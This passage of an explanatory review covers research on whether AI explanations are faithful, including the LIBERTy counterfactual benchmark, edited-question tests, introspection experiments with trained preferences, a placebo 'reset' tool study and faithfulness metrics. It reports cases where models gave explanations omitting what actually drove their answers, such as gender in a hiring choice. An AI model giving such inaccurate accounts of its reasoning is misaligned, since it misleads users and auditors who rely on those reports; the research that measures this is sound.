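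Abraham and colleagues (2022) answered such questions for restaurant reviews with CEBaB. Human writers edited each review to change one of four concepts, such as food quality, and the researchers compared a model's predictions for the two versions. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) generate the texts in *LIBERTy* from a known process that can be run again. They argue that CEBaB's edits only approximate the true alternative, because the original reviews did not come from such a process.

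That process is a structural causal model, a set of variables with an equation for each one. The equation calculates the variable from its causes plus some random noise. In LIBERTy's data on job applicants, for example, the equation for professional certificates is:

certificates = round(0.15 × (education + experience) + noise), limited to 0 or 1

Education is coded from 0 for high school to 3 for a doctorate, and experience from 0 for 2–5 years to 2 for 11–25 years. An applicant with a high school education (0), 6–10 years of experience (1) and a noise value of 0.1 has a sum of 0.15 × 1 + 0.1 = 0.25, which rounds to 0 certificates.

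To find out what would have happened if this applicant had a master's degree, Toker and colleagues follow a three-step procedure from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

1. Keep all the noise values from the original applicant.
2. Set education to 2, for a master's degree.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on education.

Experience depends partly on education, but suppose it stays in the same band. The sum for certificates is now 0.15 × 3 + 0.1 = 0.55, which rounds to 1, so the applicant gains a certificate along with the degree. Age, gender and race stay the same because education does not influence them.

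GPT-4o then writes a new personal statement from the updated facts, using the same template and persona (a short sketch of the applicant's motivation, skills and family) as the original. Its temperature is set to zero so that random word choices do not add other differences. The result is a counterfactual, a version of the text that reflects a change in one fact and the consequences of that change. The effect of the change is the explained model's prediction for the new text minus its prediction for the original.

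Toker and colleagues consider their counterfactuals "gold" relative to the process that generated the data, because they know its equations and noise, so each counterfactual is what that process would have produced. They still call them "silver" because the process is only a simplified picture of the world and the texts are synthetic. The comparison still tests faithfulness, since the effect comes from the explained model's own predictions.

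Changing one fact can also change GPT-4o's wording in ways that the equations do not describe. In one published pair, the only listed fact that changes is the applicant's socioeconomic status, from low to medium, but the new statement also adds that the applicant has led teams and increased client engagement. If a hiring model prefers the new statement, LIBERTy attributes the whole difference to socioeconomic status.

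A more basic issue is that the measured effect of a concept includes the effects of everything it causes. Suppose the bank generated its applications with a causal model in which a higher income leads people to move to a better postcode, and the lending model decides by postcode alone. Raising an applicant's income in the causal model would improve the postcode and could change the decision, so LIBERTy's method would measure an effect of income. Citing income would correctly explain how a change in the applicant's circumstances affects the decision, but it would misidentify the information the lending model uses.

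### Scoring the size and order of effects

LIBERTy compares an explanation with the measured effects in two ways. Suppose a hiring model gives each applicant probabilities of being weak, qualified or outstanding. Changing an applicant's education lowers the probability of "outstanding" by 0.15, and changing race lowers it by 0.02. The explanation has these the wrong way round:

| Change | Measured effect on weak, qualified, outstanding | Effect according to the explanation |
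|---|---|---|
| Education | +0.10, +0.05, −0.15 | +0.02, +0.03, −0.05 |
| Race | +0.01, +0.01, −0.02 | +0.12, +0.08, −0.20 |

Error distance measures how far the explanation's numbers are from the measured ones, so lower is better and 0 is a perfect match. It is the average of three quantities: the straight-line distance between the two lists, the difference between their lengths as vectors, and 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. For education, these are 0.130, 0.125 and 0.046, which average 0.10. For race, the average is 0.15.

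Order-faithfulness measures only whether the explanation puts the effects in the right order. For "outstanding", the measured effect of education minus that of race is −0.15 − (−0.02) = −0.13. According to the explanation, it is −0.05 − (−0.20) = +0.15. The signs differ, so the explanation gets no credit for this label. The signs also differ for the other two labels, so its order-faithfulness for this applicant is 0 out of 3.

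An explanation that doubled every measured effect would have a perfect order-faithfulness of 1, even though it would be wrong about the sizes. This makes the measure suitable for methods whose numbers have no fixed scale. Choosing signs at random would give a score of about 0.5. A method that often predicts no difference between two changes can score below 0.5, because zero does not match either sign.

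### Which methods did best

LIBERTy contains three datasets, with texts averaging just over 300 words:

| Dataset | Text | What the explained model predicts | Pairs of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview with a nurse | No violence, verbal or physical violence | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | Post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 932 |
| CV screening | Personal statement | Quality of the applicant, in three grades | 998 |

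Thirteen people checked samples of the texts and found 94.2% of the intended facts in them. The figure for CVs was lower, at 84.7%, so some of the changes to applicants may not appear in their CVs.

Toker and colleagues explained five models. They trained DeBERTa-v3, T5 and a small Qwen-2.5 model on the generated texts, and only prompted Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o. Most of the explanation methods they compared use matching. To estimate the effect of a master's degree, a matching method searches a set of 500 texts for the three most similar to the one being explained whose authors have that degree, then uses the explained model's predictions for them. The matching methods differ in how they define similarity. Methods that don't use matching include asking Gemini 1.5 Pro to edit the text, and concept erasure, which removes traces of a concept from the model's internal numbers.

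| Method | Error distance, all models | Order-faithfulness, all models | Error distance, DeBERTa | Error distance, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching by a network trained on the same labels | **0.34** | **0.74** | **0.16** | **0.48** |
| Matching by predicted probabilities for each concept | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Matching by the most likely value of each concept | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
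| Matching by general similarity of meaning | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Matching by a network without task training | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Edits by Gemini | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Concept erasure (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.62 | not tested |

The winning method did best on all three datasets, with an order-faithfulness of 0.76 for workplace violence, 0.75 for disease and 0.72 for CVs. However, it judges similarity with a DeBERTa model trained on the same labels as the explained models, which should make it good at finding texts that the explained DeBERTa treats alike. Its error distance is less than half that of the next best method for DeBERTa but only 0.04 lower for GPT-4o, so the advantage is small when explaining a different kind of model.

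The poor result for Gemini's edits is the reverse of what Gat and colleagues found on CEBaB in 2023, when edits by language models explained predictions better than matching did. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well on CEBaB because they edited as people do, by making small changes to short texts. LIBERTy's counterfactuals also include the consequences of a change, and Gemini does not have the equations that determine them. If Gemini changes an applicant's race but not their education, its edit may correctly show how the explained model responds to race itself and still get a low score.

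Their choice of prompt may also have made Gemini's results slightly worse. They tried four prompts on the CV data and describe the one they adopted as the best, but their table shows another prompt with a higher order-faithfulness (0.58 versus 0.54) and a lower error distance. The difference is too small to change the overall ranking.

Toker and colleagues also averaged the effects over each dataset to see which concepts mattered most. Matching with the trained network again did best, with order-faithfulness between 0.78 and 0.88. ConceptShap, a concept-based method that uses Shapley values, scored between 0.33 and 0.45. When GPT-4o rated CVs, the three most important concepts were experience, education and race. The best matching method listed education, experience and age, so an auditor who relied on it would have missed the influence of race.

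### GPT-4o and demographic concepts

LIBERTy can also show how strongly a model responds to each concept. Toker and colleagues add up the absolute changes in a model's probabilities, so moving 10 percentage points from one label to another counts as 0.2. They also calculate how much each concept changes the true label in the causal model. The figures for CVs are:

| Concept | GPT-4o | True label |
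|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.417 | 0.636 |
| Gender | 0.208 | 0.369 |
| Age | 0.355 | 0.913 |
| Education | 0.679 | 1.357 |
| Experience | 0.727 | 0.866 |
| Certificates | 0.227 | 0.599 |
| Volunteering | 0.251 | 0.586 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.237 | 0.209 |

GPT-4o responded less to gender and age than the other four models did. Toker and colleagues think GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 have low sensitivity to demographic concepts probably because their developers trained them to be less biased.

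The figures give only limited support to that idea. GPT-4o's response to education was also half the size of the effect on the true label, and its response to certificates was well under half. It was not trained on these data, so there is no particular reason to expect it to match the causal model on any concept. Llama-3.1 responded weakly to everything in the workplace violence data, with all seven scores between 0.20 and 0.23. When GPT-4o assessed nurses' risk of violence, its response to race was 0.724, higher than any other model's and higher than the effect on the true label, 0.484.

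The CV figures do not show whether GPT-4o paid attention to race. In the causal model, race affects an applicant's quality only through education and its consequences, so changing an applicant's race often changes the education mentioned in the statement. A model that ignored race and read only the qualifications would therefore still seem sensitive to race. To find out whether GPT-4o responded to race itself, researchers would need to change race and keep the rest of the text the same.

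### Existing questions without a known generating process

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, make edits of that kind to existing questions, without a causal model of how the questions were produced. GPT-4o lists the concepts in a question, then rewrites it with one concept changed or removed and everything else intact. They test self-explanations, not numerical explanation methods.

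In the paper's opening example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job, and it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the candidates' genders were swapped, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age and skills but never gender. The swap left everything else fixed, so the change in preference can't be due to a difference in qualifications.

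For their main results, Matton and colleagues collected 50 answers to every version of each question. They measure the effect of an edit by how far it shifts the probabilities of the answers:

effect = Σ p(answer after the edit) × ln[ p(answer after the edit) / p(answer before) ], summed over all possible answers

A shift from 50–50 to 74–26 gives an effect of about 0.12. These effects are averaged over the edits to each concept. A model's faithfulness score is the correlation, across the concepts in a question, between a concept's average effect and how often the model's explanations name it as an influence. The score is high when the explanations mostly name the concepts with large effects.

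The researchers used 30 questions from a test of social bias and 30 from US medical licensing exams. The brackets contain 90% credible intervals:

| Model | Social bias | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap so much that the ranking of the models is uncertain, but the individual cases are more informative. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, and asked which of them was generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always declined to choose, saying the question was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help with the measurements. The question was still just as ambiguous, so the mention of wealth must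 have contributed to GPT-4o's refusal, but its explanations never included this reason. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training is responsible.

In a medical question about a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, Claude's explanations always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07, but never her mental state on arrival, which had an effect of 0.32.

These results are more reliable than those from the single removals by Bolla and colleagues, because collecting 50 answers per version makes ordinary variation between runs less likely to be mistaken for an effect. Redundant clues remain a problem, and Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated. They also found occasional errors in GPT-4o's edits. They cannot check an edited question against the version that should have resulted, because they have no generating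 process to rerun.

The scores for single questions also need care because they depend partly on the other questions. Each question contains only a few concepts, so the researchers use a statistical model that pulls each score towards the average for the whole set. On the bake sale question, all three concepts had an effect of 0.03 on Claude. Equal effects cannot correlate with anything, so Claude's score of 0.45 must come largely from its explanations of other questions.

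## Whether models can report preferences that researchers gave them

Matton and colleagues did not know in advance what determined the models' answers to the questions they edited, so they had to estimate what each model relied on. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) instead trained preferences into two models and then asked the models to state them.

They built on two studies of what models can report about themselves. In one of them, *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict features of their own answers, such as whether the next number they gave in a sequence would be odd or even. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama's, although GPT-4o had trained on the same examples of Llama's behaviour. But a model could do this by working out its answer internally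 and then reporting the feature, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge, and that would reveal nothing about why it gives the answer.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of risky choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. This came closer to models reporting their reasons, but risk-seeking is a broad tendency. Plunkett and colleagues wanted to know whether models could give exact numbers for their preferences.

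### Five random weights for each of 100 characters

The experiment used GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and it had five steps:

1. Invent 100 characters who each make one kind of choice. Macbeth always chooses between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options always differ in the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height.
2. Give each character five random weights between −100 and +100, one per attribute. These are the target weights.
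3. Use the weights to generate 50 choices per character, or 5,000 in total, and train the models on them. The training examples never state the weights.
4. Have the trained models make 50 new choices for each character, every one in a separate chat. Logistic regression then finds the weights that best fit these choices, called the learned weights.
5. In further separate chats, show the models ten more pairs of options per character. Ask them to report how heavily they weigh each attribute, without stating a choice, and average the ten reports.

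Suppose Macbeth's weights are −80 for ceiling height and +40 for natural light, and two condos differ only in these two features. On a scale from 0 to 1, condo A scores 0.9 for ceiling height and 0.5 for light, so its total is −72 + 20 = −52. Condo B scores 0.2 and 0.3, so its total is −16 + 12 = −4. Macbeth chooses B, the darker condo with the lower ceilings, because its total is higher.

Because the weights are random, a merely plausible report, such as one based on the guess that a buyer wants high ceilings and plenty of light, should not correlate with the learned weights. The researchers checked this by asking the original models, without the new training, for their weights. The separate chats also prevent a model from inferring a preference from its earlier choices.

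The researchers compared the models' reports with the learned weights, not the target weights, because a model may not have learned the intended preferences exactly.

| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights with target weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Original models' reports with learned weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained models' reports with learned weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
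| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, the researchers trained the models on the correct weights of 50 characters and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the two groups, so the models were never tested on characters whose weights they had been trained on. Plunkett and colleagues note that the best correlation found in people who report their own weights is about 0.80.

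A correlation of 0.54 is clear evidence that the reports contain information about the choices, but it leaves about 71% of the variation in the reports unexplained (1 − 0.54²). Some of this is measurement error, since 50 choices give only a rough estimate of five weights. The most generous assumption is that GPT-4o learned the target weights perfectly and that measurement error alone reduced the first correlation in the table from 1 to 0.84. The corrected correlation for the reports would then be 0.54 / 0.84 = 0.64, which still leaves 59% of the variation unexplained.

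If both sets of weights followed bell curves centred on zero, the reported direction of a preference would be wrong about 32% of the time at a correlation of 0.54, and about 23% of the time at 0.74. For example, Macbeth would be reported to like high ceilings when the choices show the opposite.

A third experiment tested preferences that the models already had. It used 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal, and estimated each character's weights from 100 choices. Training on accurate reports about the original characters raised the correlation for the new ones from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

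Because this experiment does not use random weights, plausible guesses could pass for accurate reports. A model may use the same common sense to choose Jean Valjean's cereal and to describe his tastes, and the researchers did not check how well a different model could guess the weights. The improvement after training is harder to dismiss, because training on random weights teaches nothing about cereal. But the training may have taught the models how to use the scale, for instance by giving a negative number to an attribute that counts against an option.

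### Introspection or a learned self-description

Accurate reports suggest introspection, which roughly means that a model learns about itself from its own internal states. But training on Macbeth's choices could have separately taught the model to choose low ceilings and to report a negative weight for ceiling height. The report would then be accurate without depending on the process that makes the choice. Plunkett and colleagues raise this possibility and say they are "agnostic" about whether the models introspected.

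A method that changes a model's internal state may also change the model's report by a route that does not pass through that state. Morris and Plunkett (2025) call this problem "causal bypassing" in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. Suppose a bank trains a lending model to decide by postcode, and the training also teaches the model to print "postcode" as its explanation. The explanation would be accurate, but if the bank then edited the network to decide by income, the model might still print "postcode".

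A report produced in this way still counts as faithful on the definition used here, because it is accurate. But Morris and Plunkett argue that stored self-descriptions may fail in unfamiliar situations, since training cannot supply one for every situation.

Some evidence seems to favour introspection. When Binder and colleagues retrained a model to change its behaviour, its predictions about itself followed the new behaviour. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey says that the risk-seeking result requires privileged access, meaning access to information about a model that outsiders lack. Lindsey also cites a study in which training could change only one fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal state. The model still learned to take risks and to describe itself as risk-seeking, which Lindsey takes as a sign of introspection. Neither result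 rules out causal bypassing. Retraining could update the self-description along with the behaviour, and the one set of numbers could directly influence both.

#### Looking for a shared cause

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with open models, whose internal workings they could examine. Early in training, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model showed a correlation of 0.82 between learned and target weights, but only 0.25 between reports and learned weights. Later in training, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the training contained only choices. A model can therefore learn to choose according to given preferences before it can describe them accurately.

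Not all models reported accurately. Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned the choices well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with the learned weights, which the researchers cannot explain. The 0.83 is also a favourable case, because the researchers tried 15 training configurations and kept the one with the best average of choice accuracy and faithfulness.

A model's ability to report a preference seems to depend on where the network stores it. The 14-billion-parameter model could not report its preferences accurately when the researchers trained all 40 of its layers, but it did much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Training only later layers did not help. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the parts of the network that put information into words can use a preference only if it is stored early enough.

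They then tested whether reports and choices share a cause. They added adapters, which are small trainable modules, to the early and late versions of the 32-billion-parameter model, and trained each adapter on one new character. For each adapter, they estimated how much each of its parts contributed to the choices and to the reports, and took the cosine between the two lists of contributions. The cosine averaged 0.34 for 32 adapters with faithful reports and 0.08 for 32 with unfaithful ones. CC-SHAP makes a similar comparison using parts of the input instead of parts of the network.

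An intervention supported this result. The researchers switched on only the parts that contributed most to one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. Faithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of the effect.

This is good evidence that choices and reports can use the same stored preference, but the link to faithfulness is less certain. All the faithful adapters were attached to the late version of the model and all the unfaithful ones to the early version, so the extra training could have caused the difference in some other way. When the researchers compared 100 characters within the early version alone, the correlation between similarity and faithfulness was only 0.197, with a 95% interval from 0.006 to 0.375. They also caution that their measure can be used to distinguish groups of models but not to assess an individual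 one.

#### A stricter standard

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for introspection, which a shared cause alone would not meet. The report must depend on something the input does not reveal, and it must come from an internal representation of the model's own processing. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers inside the network became unusually large. It would often be right, but it would fail the second condition because nothing in it would represent the large numbers as a state of the model.

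Singh and colleagues call the study by Plunkett and colleagues the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind. They accept that it largely meets the first condition, because a model cannot guess the random weights from the prompt, but say it does not settle whether the second is met. A model might recall that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings in the same way it might recall a fact about a character in a novel.

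Their own experiments use other designs. In one, a researcher adds numbers representing a concept to a model's internal state and asks the model whether it detects an injected "thought". Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often detected the injection, with few false alarms. But they also reported an injection when the researchers had only written in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some topic. Even when "the prompt was manipulated" was an answer option, the models could not reliably tell the two cases apart. The models may have detected something odd without identifying it as internal.

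A model can contain information that it cannot yet report. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave a model nine sentences, disturbed its internal processing of one, and asked it which one. Early in training, a simple classifier that read the model's internal numbers found the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance, 11.1%. By the end of training, the classifier was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%.

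The classifier also did better than chance on networks with random weights, as the probes did on random copies of BERT. Rubin and colleagues conclude that a disturbance leaves an easily readable trace, so a model that can report the disturbance may have no wider access to its own computation. Their result does not contradict the findings on preferences, which involve no disturbance.

Other researchers are more confident. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning how they tend to respond, although their performance does not carry over easily between tasks. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) presents a trained add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned, but leaves open whether this is introspection in the strict sense. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) found that an earlier add-on of this kind was less reliable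 on models trained differently from those it had learned from.

Someone who wants to know why a model made a decision doesn't need the stricter standard. If the model's choices depend on a stored preference for low ceilings, and the model retrieves that same preference to report it, the report describes that dependence faithfully. The reader needs to know that the report would change if the preference did, and Atkinson and colleagues have some evidence of this for a narrow kind of choice.

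### A tool that does nothing

Researchers can also test self-reports by making a change that should not affect them. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, had four models try to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt with a new error message. With each action, the models also had to rate how unpleasant their current state was, from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

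In some runs, the models could use a tool described as one that "clears internal caches and resets the system to a neutral processing state". It only returned a message that the reset was complete. In the control runs, a neutral tool returned a message that the system was working normally. Each model had ten runs with each tool, and no model ever completed the task.

The table shows the average change in the rating between using a tool and taking the next action. The last column is an estimate of the extra drop caused by the "reset" description, with a 95% interval.

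| Model | After the "reset" tool | After the neutral tool | Extra drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 | 0.27 ± 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 | 1.42 ± 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 | 1.24 ± 1.11 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 | 0.77 ± 0.77 |

All four models' ratings fell after they used the "reset" tool, so Szeider concludes that all four failed. The neutral tool matters as a comparison because a model may use a tool when its rating is unusually high, and the rating might then have fallen anyway. GPT-5.1's rating did not fall significantly more with the reset tool than with the neutral one, and the result for Grok 4 is borderline. GPT-5.1 also started from a low average of about 2, so its rating had little room to fall.

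The ground truth here is weaker than it looks, because Szeider knows that the tool did not affect the task, but the models were rating their own state, which nobody has measured independently. Szeider compares the tool to a placebo. A patient who takes a sugar pill and reports less pain may be telling the truth, because expecting relief can reduce pain. Similarly, the tool's description might have changed something inside the model, which the model then reported accurately. The ratings would then be faithful, though still a poor guide to progress on the task.

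Another version of the test is harder to explain in this way. Szeider told the models to base their ratings only on whether submissions were succeeding and to ignore the tool's language about strain. Gemini's ratings still fell by about 1.7 points after it used the tool, and Grok's by about 1.1, although no submission had succeeded. This version had no neutral tool for comparison, so part of the fall may have another cause. Claude Opus 4.5 never used the tool in this version, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable result.

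### Asking a model what would change its answer

Researchers can check some self-explanations without planting anything in the model. Madsen and colleagues asked a model to edit a CV so that its answer about the candidate would change, then gave it the edited CV in a new chat to see whether the answer did change. But a model can pass this check by changing far more than necessary, which makes its explanation true but unhelpful, like telling someone who narrowly missed out on a loan that a billionaire would have got one.

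In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) measured whether models could find the smallest change to a case that would flip their own prediction. They used small artificial datasets in which a model predicts someone's income, a house price or heart disease from two to four facts. Each dataset contained every allowed combination of those facts, between 1,600 and 1,936 cases. The researchers collected the model's prediction for every case and used these to find the nearest case with the opposite prediction, so the ground truth came entirely from the model's own behaviour.

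The seven models, when just asked for a change that would reverse their prediction, usually gave one that worked, but it was the smallest possible in only 2.9% of cases. OpenAI's o3 gave a change that worked every time on all three datasets. But when asked what would push a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, in 46% of cases it chose the largest house available, with four floors, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet.

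When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little. On the income data, the share of edits that reversed the prediction fell from an average of 97% to 36%. Across all three datasets, the models found the smallest working change 14.9% of the time. A person who followed such advice would often get the same prediction as before.

Mayne and colleagues tested two simpler explanations for these failures. Unstable predictions were not the main cause, at least for Llama 3.3 70B on the income data, because 91.4% of its failed edits failed under all 50 rewordings of the prediction question. Difficulty measuring the size of a change could not explain the results either, because o3 always correctly identified which of four cases was closest to a given one.

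The reasoning text of one DeepSeek-R1 model suggests another cause. In 30 examples that the researchers read, the model compared the sizes of possible edits correctly but never tried to predict its own response to them. It often wrote as if some other system were making the decision. When the researchers told it to predict its own answer to each candidate edit, the share of edits that worked on the house-price data rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

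## Testing faithfulness scores with edited models and planted hints

When Parcalabescu and Frank ran eight tests on the same models, the tests disagreed, and the comparison could not show which was right. To find out, researchers need pairs of explanations where they know which one is faithful. A good faithfulness score should rate the faithful one higher, and a score's diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which it does.

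*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) constructs such pairs with a framework called Causal Diagnosticity. The framework edits two copies of a model so that both give the same answer for different reasons. Suppose one copy is edited to treat Berlin as the capital of France, and the other to treat London as the capital. Asked whether Paris is the capital of France, both answer "no". The explanation "No, because the capital is Berlin" is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second, and the reverse holds for "No, because the capital is London". A reader would find both explanations equally absurd, so their plausibility doesn't indicate which one is faithful.

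The formula is:

diagnosticity = (1/N) × Σ 1[ F(faithful explanation) > F(unfaithful explanation) ], summed over N pairs

Here F is the faithfulness score under test, and 1[…] equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. If F is 0.7 for "Berlin" and 0.4 for "London" on the first copy, that pair counts as 1. If F orders 150 of 200 pairs correctly, its diagnosticity is 0.75. Random decimals would give about 0.50.

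### Four tasks and seven scores

The framework has four tasks:

- Fact-checking uses yes-or-no questions like the one about Paris.
- Analogies link cities with countries. A model might match Paris with France because Paris is the capital, or only because it is a city there. Giving one copy a different capital leaves it just the second reason.
- Object counting asks how many things in a list belong to a type, such as fruit. The edits change which type a thing belongs to.
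- Multi-hop reasoning combines several facts. One question asks whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar, who had three children. The edits say that Genghis Khan had seven or eleven children instead of sixteen, which leaves the answer at "yes".

The two main models were Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava edited a model by writing the new fact at the top of the prompt and telling the model to use it, so the two "copies" were the same network with different instructions. They also prepared the explanations in advance instead of letting the models write them.

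They tested seven scores, including CC-SHAP, which they applied both to explanations written after the answer and to chains of thought. These are the results from an early version of the paper, with Qwen's figure first in each cell and Gemma's second:

| Score | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, explanation after answer | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.345 / 0.898 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.475 / 0.560 |
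| Simulatability | 0.013 / 0.077 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.011 / 0.011 | 0.005 / 0.020 |
| Counterfactual edits | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| Chain cut short | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
| Chain replaced with dots | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Mistake inserted | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
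| Chain reworded | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |

No score was significantly above 0.50 on every task with both models. Rewording came closest, scoring above 0.50 in all eight cases, but significantly so in only five, and its best result was 0.609. No score was significantly above 0.50 on multi-hop reasoning.

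According to the published version of November 2025, however, the best score overall is the one that replaces the chain with dots, possibly because the test changed. The early version replaced every character with dots, while a later paper by the same researchers replaces the whole chain with a single "..." and cites their 2025 results as evidence that this is more reliable. The low figures in the dots row may therefore not apply to the newer test.

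### Why the yes-or-no scores came out near zero

Simulatability and counterfactual edits look useless in the table partly because the formula counts ties as failures. Both give only a pass or a fail, so the two explanations in a pair tie whenever both pass or both fail.

If a coin toss decides whether each explanation passes, the faithful explanation passes and the unfaithful one fails in a quarter of pairs, so the coin has a diagnosticity of 0.25. A test that passes a share *p* of explanations at random has a diagnosticity of *p* × (1 − *p*), which is only 0.09 if it passes 10% or 90% of them. The chance level is 0.50 only for scores that almost never tie.

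So we can't judge how good a yes-or-no test is from a diagnosticity of 0.05 alone. Out of 100 pairs, the test might get 5 right and 1 wrong and tie on 94, which would make it informative on the few pairs where it doesn't tie. Or it might get 5 right and 20 wrong and tie on 75, which would make it misleading. Counting each tie as half a success would give 0.52 in the first case and 0.425 in the second, and would put the chance level at 0.50 for every kind of score.

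The framework almost guarantees ties on simulatability. A second model, Llama 3.2 3B, receives the explanation and then answers the same question as the explained model. Whether the explanation gives Berlin or London as the capital of France, the second model should answer that Paris is not the capital, so both explanations predict the explained model's answer equally well. Asking whether London is the capital would separate them, because the two copies would answer differently. The near-zero results are therefore weak evidence about simulatability in the usual sense, which concerns predictions on other inputs.

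Zaman and Srivastava also compared yes-or-no and continuous versions of the four tests that alter the chain of thought. The continuous versions, which appear in the table above, measure how far the probability of the answer moves. If cutting the chain short lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.60, the score is 0.30. For rewording, where a faithful chain should leave the answer alone, the score is 1 minus the change. Averaging the published figures for Qwen over the four tasks gives:

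| Test | Yes-or-no version | Continuous version |
|---|---|---|
| Chain cut short | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Chain replaced with dots | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| Mistake inserted | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| Chain reworded | 0.13 | 0.56 |

The continuous version did better in all 16 comparisons, but most of the gain comes from breaking ties. Random decimals would also break ties, and would reach 0.50. Only the 0.02 to 0.08 above that suggests that the scores can identify a faithful explanation. The published version still finds continuous scores more diagnostic in general, but adds that they can be sensitive to noise and the choice of model.

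### Whether the edits worked

The ground truth in these pairs is correct only if the edits work. If an instruction fails to change a copy's belief, the explanation that the researchers count as faithful is false.

Zaman and Srivastava checked this with perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model. An edited copy should have lower perplexity on its own explanation than on the alternative. This was true of nearly all the fact-checking pairs, somewhat fewer of the multi-hop reasoning and counting pairs, and fewer than half of the analogy pairs, probably because the analogy edits contradicted widely known facts. The explanations Qwen wrote itself often failed to state the edited facts in the analogy and counting tasks, which also suggests that some edits failed.

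Wrong labels can hide a good score. Suppose that a share *r* of the pairs have the right label, that the rest have their labels reversed, and that a score picks the truly faithful explanation a share *a* of the time. Then:

measured diagnosticity = r × a + (1 − r) × (1 − a)

With r = 0.8 and a = 0.9, the result is 0.74. With r = 0.5, it is 0.50 whatever the value of a, and with r = 0.4, even a perfect score (a = 1) gets only 0.40. CC-SHAP's low results for Qwen on analogies might therefore be a good sign.

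CC-SHAP's results of 0.898 and 0.939 for Gemma are harder to reconcile with the perplexity check. If fewer than half of the labels were right, CC-SHAP could score that high only if nearly all of the labels were wrong and it nearly always rated the unfaithful explanation higher. More likely, either perplexity is a poor check on the edits, or CC-SHAP is picking up a difference other than faithfulness, such as the explanations' wording.

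The perplexity check may be unreliable in general, because the new fact is already in the prompt. An explanation that repeats the fact will have low perplexity under the edited copy even if the copy's answer came from somewhere else. Comparing each copy's answer with the unedited model's would be a better check. If the unedited model answers that Paris is the capital of France and the edited copy answers that it is not, the edit must have changed the answer. This would not work for the question about Genghis Khan, where the answer is "yes" with or without the edit. A copy could produce that answer from information the model already had, without using the new number of children.

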